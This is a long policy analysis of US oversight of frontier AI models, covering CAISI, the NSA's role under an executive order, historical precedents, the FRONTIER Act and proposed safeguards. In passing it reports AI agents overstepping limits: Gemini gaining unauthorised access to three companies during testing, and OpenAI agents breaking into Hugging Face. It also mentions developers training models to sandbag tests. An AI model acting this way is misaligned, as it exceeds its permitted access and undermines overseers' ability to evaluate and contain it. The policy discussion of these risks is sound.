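Before the order, developers mainly dealt with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements were voluntary, as the new framework is, and CAISI has no power to block the release of a model that does badly in testing.

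The centre kept a role in the new arrangements. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards in June and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's civilian testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that another part of their department had cited as grounds for the ban.

| | CAISI | NSA under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Commerce | Defense |
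| How it gets unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary framework |
| Tests | Can publish methods and results | Classified |
| Formal decision | None | Designates covered frontier models |
| Other work | Technical standards and guidance | Foreign intelligence and the defence of classified systems |

CAISI has an advantage in public trust because it does not break into anyone's computers and can publish its methods, which lets developers and outside scientists find mistakes in them. The NSA knows more about how foreign services hack and can compare a model's abilities with its own secret tools. CAISI could test safeguards and publish what it can, while the NSA handles the most dangerous hacking tests. The order does little to ensure this division of work, because it does not list Commerce, CAISI's parent department, among those the NSA's director must consult before designating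 a model.

### The case for the NSA's role

VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, and the agency has spent decades making and breaking codes. "Only" is too strong, given CAISI's work on Fable, but CAISI is far smaller than the NSA, and CISA has been losing staff.

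The work also needs some secrecy. A detailed public test of hacking ability would help attackers choose a model, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. In cryptography, publishing a way to break encryption before banks and governments have changed their systems could expose years of stored messages. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts this reasoning for encryption, saying that the government is right to decide "who sees what when". He also benefits from good relations with the government, but the argument does not depend on his motives.

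The NSA can also act quickly. VandeHei reports that it issued its December warning about encryption sooner than even the companies expected, and that all three were pleased with the guidance that followed. A civilian regulator writing a formal rule would have needed months. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said cooperation between the companies and the government is essential to national security.

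Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order provides a workable structure but should have made it mandatory. A mandatory arrangement would end the uncertainty over what happens when a company declines, but it would need an act of Congress.

### The case against it

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the secret framework, the June ban and the GPT-5.6 request together amount to licensing without a law. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, reaches nearly the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress does not object to government intervention as such, and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

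Its main concern is favouritism. If officials choose trusted partners in secret, they could give one political party's organisation early access to a powerful model and refuse the other's. They could also delay one company's release while approving a rival's. No evidence has emerged that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did. Heath expects the leading developers to do well under such a system because they, unlike smaller competitors, help design the rules.

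The administration could keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may last, what a developer can do if it disagrees, and how many models it has delayed. None of this would help a hacker, so the refusal to release any part of the framework is hard to defend on security grounds.

The dual hat creates a conflict of interest between guarding against a model's hacking abilities and using them, and the same conflict exists within the NSA. The concern predates AI. In 2013, after leaks suggested that the NSA had weakened a public encryption standard, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the agency's defensive work to a separate agency, but the government kept that work at the NSA. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence service, and that their own governments may object.

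The conflict can also benefit the public, because people who break into networks are best at recognising dangerous tools. But a developer cannot independently check how the NSA uses what it learns.

Accountability is the weakest part of the arrangement. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, finds nothing in the order about who has the final say if the 30 days end while officials and a developer still disagree. The developer can formally go ahead, but it might expect an export-control letter from Commerce, whose officials did not make the NSA's assessment and may not be able to publish it. The Brennan Center also doubts that the agencies can do the job well, citing cuts at CISA, the Treasury's lack of expertise and a purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, described the process as "almost vibes-based" and blamed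 the improvised decisions of June on a failure to hire experts beforehand.

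## Whether intelligence and military oversight would outlast the emergency

A Cyber UCG must dissolve once agencies no longer need it, so a major attack would not by itself leave anyone in charge of model developers. Lasting oversight would need another basis and could take three forms. The NSA or the military might keep getting access to models, including unreleased ones. They might gain the power to delay or block releases, or the authority to make binding rules on how developers test and secure their models.

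The NSA will very likely continue to have access to AI models, with or without an attack, because it already has much of that access and wants the models for its own work. It is unlikely to have formal power to block releases, though informal pressure with the same effect could easily continue. Binding rules made by an intelligence or military body are the least likely outcome.

### Access, delay and rules

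The NSA can get a model through the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 or buy access like any other customer. Purchases could continue even if a later president revoked the order, because the June directive on adopting AI is a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, as Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains. Defense One reports that federal customers could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by August, a month after the public release.

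Developers may also keep offering early access because they fear legal liability if they refuse. The law firm McDermott warns in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that the voluntary framework could evolve into a "standard of care", the level of caution that courts expect of a reasonable company. If a developer skipped the NSA's test and criminals then used its model to shut down a hospital, the victims' lawyers would cite the skipped test as evidence of negligence.

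No federal body has a general power to hold back an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to get Anthropic's models withdrawn, and OpenAI limited its release at officials' request. After an attack, the NSA would probably assess models in secret while another department pressed companies to hold them back. A formal blocking power would need a statute, and Trump said in September that he would not allow a slowdown of AI development, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. But his administration has slowed particular models and research, so his statement is stronger evidence against a general power to delay releases than against further requests to individual companies.

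The NSA would be poorly suited to making rules, because a regulator has to justify its rules in public and the NSA's test for dangerous models is classified. Cyber Command is even less suited to the job, because it operates mainly abroad and has no experience regulating companies.

### Pipeline security directives after 2021

Before the attack on Colonial Pipeline on 7 May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had offered pipeline companies only voluntary cybersecurity guidelines. On 27 May it issued a directive that required the most important operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, review their defences and report incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second directive in July ordered specific protections. TSA relied on a law Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, which lets it skip public comment when transport security requires immediate action.

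The directives were temporary, but TSA renewed them every year until at least 2025. Companies complained that the July directive required measures unsuited to industrial equipment, so in 2022 TSA rewrote it to set goals and let companies choose the methods. TSA did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack.

In this case, a cyberattack led TSA to replace voluntary guidance with binding orders in under three weeks, and the orders lasted for years without a new vote in Congress. Officials could try to make the voluntary framework for AI models binding in the same way. But TSA could move quickly only because it already had the power to issue emergency orders, and no agency has a comparable power over model developers. Although the attackers were foreign criminals, the new role went to a civilian agency that already dealt with the industry rather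 than to the NSA.

### Surveillance law after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders, and to collect telephone and internet records in bulk. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005. The administration placed them under the surveillance court's supervision in January 2007. Congress passed a temporary law that August and enacted Section 702 in July 2008. It renewed the section in 2012, 2018 and 2024, then let it lapse in June 2026, though collection continues for now.

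Telephone companies that had helped the NSA had good reason to want a statute, because they faced dozens of lawsuits, and the 2008 law protected them. If model developers pause research at the NSA's request, their shareholders or customers could also ask what legal duty required it. The developers might then ask Congress to put the arrangement into law, which would make it more accountable but also harder to end.

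The surveillance programme is good evidence that secret access can become permanent, but weak evidence that a power to block releases or make rules could. Intercepting foreign communications was already the NSA's job. The 2008 law gave an expanded version of that job a firmer legal basis, but did not let the agency decide which products a telephone company could sell.

The bulk collection of Americans' telephone records began under the same 2001 authorisation but ended differently. The surveillance court approved it in 2006 under another law, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed it in June 2013. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the collection. Congress voted to end it the next month,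 and it stopped that November. The NSA abandoned a narrower replacement in 2019 after technical problems.

Ending the programme took 14 years, and might have taken longer without the leak. Opponents could argue that it intruded on millions of people and achieved little. Both arguments would be harder to make against oversight of AI models, because testing a model need not expose anyone's private messages, and the NSA can use a good model every day.

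### Cyber bodies and rules that did not last

President Obama created the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center in February 2015, after North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence closed it as a separate body ten years later. The Cyber Safety Review Board began work after the SolarWinds hack and lasted about three years. The White House abolished its Cybersecurity Coordinator in 2018, nine years after creating the post. Presidents had set up all three by executive action, so later officials could end them without asking Congress.

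Regulations made after an attack can be rescinded even faster. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon break-ins, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. In November, under new leadership, it rescinded the ruling.

A body established by statute is better protected, though not completely. The National Cyber Director's office has survived several changes of director. CISA was also established by statute, but it has lost about a third of its staff.

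A White House body for AI emergencies, such as the Super Intelligence Force, could therefore easily disappear under the next president. The NSA, by contrast, has existed since 1952 and would absorb the new work into a large permanent organisation. Even if a later president took the work away, the NSA would still have the staff, tests and industry contacts it had built up.

### What could carry oversight forward

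The table compares the documents that officials could use to continue oversight after an emergency.

| Instrument | Who can end it | Does it expire? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president or a successor, in a day; Congress, by statute | Only if the order sets a date | Yes, if someone it harms has grounds to sue; Executive Order 14409 creates no new right to do so |
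| Classified memorandum | The president or a successor; Congress, if it knows enough to act | Usually not | In theory, but few people would know they had a case, and the government could invoke state secrets |
| Contract | The agency, usually at will; the company, as the terms allow | Normally, after a fixed term | Yes, in disputes between the parties; outsiders can seldom sue |
| Export-control order | The Commerce Department or the president; Congress, by statute | Only if the order sets a date; the 2018 law behind it is permanent | Very little, apart from constitutional claims |
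| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house | Only if Congress sets a date | Yes, and a court can strike it down |

Developers are also exposed because an executive order is easy to change. Executive Order 14409 rules out a mandatory licence for AI models, but "Voluntary today does not mean voluntary forever", as another law firm, Linklaters, writes in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. A president could remove that assurance immediately after an attack, though officials would still need a statute to force companies to obtain a licence.

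An arrangement based on a classified memorandum and contracts would probably last longest without a vote in Congress. The memorandum would direct agencies to seek early access to models, and developers would agree to provide it to sell to the government. Each contract renewal would then look like a routine purchase. A company could refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but it might lose other government business.

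The table omits informal requests because they have no document to revoke, no expiry date, and usually no formal decision for a court to review. The pause in cryptography research appears to have begun with such a request. An informal request lasts as long as the company thinks refusing would be worse for it than complying.

### The argument that an attack would entrench the NSA

After a major attack, the president would want to know which other models could do the same thing. The NSA already has the test and the staff, and the Brennan Center says it has largely escaped the steep cuts made elsewhere. A new agency would need money, premises and security clearances before it could test anything, so the first assignment would probably go to the NSA.

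The agency's role could then grow without a public decision. If officials lowered the secret threshold for covered frontier models after an attack, more models would qualify, and developers might be the only outsiders to notice. The president could also expand the agency's duties by classified memorandum, as George W. Bush did in 2001.

Control of the evidence would also help the NSA keep its oversight role after the emergency. If the case against a model rested on intercepted messages, few officials outside the intelligence agencies could check it. A Commerce official with the legal power to act might then sign an order based largely on the NSA's judgement.

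### The argument that an attack would favour civilian agencies

Civilian departments hold nearly all the powers that bind private companies. The order that gave the NSA its central role also requires officials to consult the Commerce secretary, among others. The May draft did not include the secretary, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the texts, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

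Many companies would also prefer a civilian regulator. Foreign customers may distrust a model that an American spy agency has examined, and a developer can more easily explain a published Commerce rule than a secret NSA request. The NSA may not want the job either. A regulator must answer lawsuits and reveal some of its reasoning, and a bitter dispute with a developer could damage cooperation that the NSA values more than formal authority.

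CISA and the Treasury are short of staff and expertise, but Congress can give a department legal authority before it has enough experts. Most likely, Commerce would sign the orders and the NSA would do much of the secret technical work. Civilians would then have formal oversight, but the NSA would have a great deal of influence over it.

### How the attacker's identity would change the outcome

The case for the NSA is strongest when a foreign state is behind the attack, because the agency can collect intelligence on the attackers abroad. Yet after Russia's SolarWinds campaign, President Biden's main domestic response was a May 2021 executive order on the security of software sold to the government, which civilian agencies mostly carried out. In January 2022, the NSA gained authority to issue emergency directives, but only for national security systems. An AI-enabled attack by a state would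 probably give the NSA more access to developers' models and threat information, while Commerce would impose any duty to check customers' identities. If the attackers had used a freely downloaded foreign model, access to American developers' unreleased models would have done little to prevent the attack.

An attack by a criminal gang would do the least to strengthen the NSA's role. The FBI would lead the investigation, and Congress would be more likely to ask why the hospital or pipeline had been vulnerable. New duties might fall on the victims' industry instead of the AI developer, as they did after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

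If an AI agent carried out the attack without instruction, there would be no foreign enemy to spy on, and the problem would look more like an unsafe product than espionage. The evidence so far points towards a civilian regulator. Cilluffo and Sellers note that Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three companies during testing, following similar disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A series of such failures would make a stronger case for binding rules than an attack by a state or a gang, because developers would be responsible for the conduct being regulated. The NSA could still advise on the rules, just as it helped to write the voluntary guidance of October 2026.

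Officials might have to act before they knew the cause. TSA issued its first pipeline directive 20 days after the attack, and investigators in the invented case needed ten days to identify the cause. If the president suspected a foreign state in the first week and gave the NSA new duties, those duties could continue even after investigators found that a company's own agent was responsible.

### Bills that would assign oversight

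The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. It would give oversight of frontier developers to the Commerce Department. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would make rules, receive incident reports and license private "independent verification organizations".

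The bill would bring about all three outcomes under civilian control:

- **Access:** Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see their unredacted records at any time.
- **Delay:** The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
- **Rules:** The under secretary would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need an annual audit.

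A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help people make a cyber weapon, that attack without meaningful human oversight, or that escape control, so it could apply to all three kinds of attacker. But it would miss most ordinary hacking. In the invented case, officials would have to show that another blackout could reach either threshold.

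The emergency procedure in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger was too imminent to wait. That order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times with a new finding. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the secretary had to look at the facts again. For a developer whose rivals release new models every few months, that could be most of the model's commercial life.

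The FRONTIER Act came out in the week when OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office presented the escape as the kind of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors". *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, then sought to add rules on containing models during tests and pressed for a committee vote in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it does not appear to have reached a House floor vote.

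Several other bills would put a civilian department in charge. On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced one that would write Commerce's AI testing centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026) as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan's broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the Commerce secretary appoint the centre's director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Putting the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but would not by itself let it block a release.

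Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose the Energy Department to run government testing of AI models under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers above a set level of computing power to submit models for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy is a civilian department, but it also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it could do classified tests without handing control to the NSA. However, it has less experience of foreign hacking than the NSA does.

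Industry has resisted parts of this programme. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the audits and to the information developers would have to share. Congress has also moved slowly. Saxena's (2026) *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* found that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. A major attack could speed up a bill that was already drafted, which gives the FRONTIER Act's sponsors an advantage over anyone who has yet to draft one.

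### The defence and intelligence bills for 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, often with the intelligence authorisation act attached, so the two bills offer a quick route for new powers. The armed services and intelligence committees write these bills. They work closely with the NSA and Cyber Command, and would be more likely than the commerce committees that handle technology companies to give those two organisations a role.

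The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The House Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 intelligence bill on 20 July. *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026) describes that bill as increasing investment in AI and strengthening oversight and financial accountability for the intelligence agencies. More money for AI would help the NSA use and test models but would not give it power over their developers. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December, and negotiators can still add provisions.

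### What the next Congress may change

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act is well placed for reintroduction because members of both parties wrote it. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena documents, including the voluntary framework that the administration has refused to publish.

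President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a Democratic majority could more easily restrict the NSA's role through conditions on its funding. He would have to accept those conditions or risk losing a larger spending bill. Democrats might not agree on what to restrict, though. Many want stronger controls on AI companies, while others are wary of giving this administration any new power.

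Creating a military service for AI would also require an act of Congress. In September, Trump proposed an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force, according to *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"* (Pantazi, 2026). Congress established the Space Force by statute in 2019. The task force that Trump announced in October can recommend a larger role for the military but cannot create a new branch of the armed forces.

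### Published forecasts

No published forecast appears to put a probability on the NSA or Cyber Command gaining lasting oversight of developers after an attack. The existing predictions are qualitative. Matt Hayden told CyberScoop to expect a turf war, and the law firms warned that voluntary cooperation could become harder to refuse.

A useful forecast would need to give separate odds for access, delay and rules, and to compare those odds with and without an attack, since the largest changes of 2026 came without one. A forecast of only whether the NSA will have "a role" in five years would not be useful, because the agency has one now and almost certainly still will.

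### Proposed safeguards and the objections to them

Expiry dates force officials to justify a power again. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day limits are much shorter than the usual gap between renewals of surveillance law. But officials can keep renewing an emergency measure for years, as the pipeline directives show. A useful power may also lapse at a bad moment because Congress is arguing about something else, as happened to the 2015 information-sharing law. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by requiring a new finding based on current facts, but not a new vote.

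Court review would let a developer challenge a mistaken order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the application. Commerce would have to prove its case and show the developer all the information it had relied on. Ordinary court review would begin only after a final order, although constitutional challenges could start earlier. The NSA might refuse to share an intercept with Commerce if the disclosure rule meant a company's lawyers would see it, and Commerce would then have a weaker case for a justified order.

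**Inspectors general**, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read secret files that outsiders cannot. In a 2008 surveillance law, Congress required a joint review of President Bush's secret surveillance programme. The inspectors general reported in 2009 that most intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming specific successes it had directly contributed to. A similar review could check whether the NSA had misused developers' secrets or treated rival companies unequally. But the 2009 report came almost eight years after the programme began, and a president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

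Public reporting would show how often officials had used their powers. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish final orders, explain any redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days. Commerce would not have to publish provisional orders, so the public might not learn about a 45-day suspension from the government. Security officials could object that even a bare count would reveal too much, because with so few leading developers, readers could often guess which company had received an order. That concern is a reason to delay some details, but it is a weak justification for keeping the rules themselves secret.

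Independent evaluators inside the companies would reduce the government's dependence on the NSA. Cilluffo and Sellers want these evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's and freedom to publish safety findings, under common standards from NIST. They also propose checkpoints at which a developer would have to show that its safeguards matched its model's abilities. Uncertainty would not automatically allow the developer to continue. Because some uncertainty always remains, a cautious official could hold up almost any powerful model. Cilluffo and Sellers accept that American security cannot depend on similar restraint from a Chinese developer.

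Making one procedure the only legal way to restrict a frontier model in an emergency would do the most to keep the NSA from gaining the power to block models. The FRONTIER Act would bar every federal official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's emergency orders. A developer could sue over any attempt to avoid the procedure. But the president might claim wider constitutional powers in a national emergency. Officials could also give a different reason for acting, such as keeping a model away from foreigners, which was the stated purpose of the June export controls. The right to sue would be of little use to a company that had voluntarily complied with a private request from the NSA.
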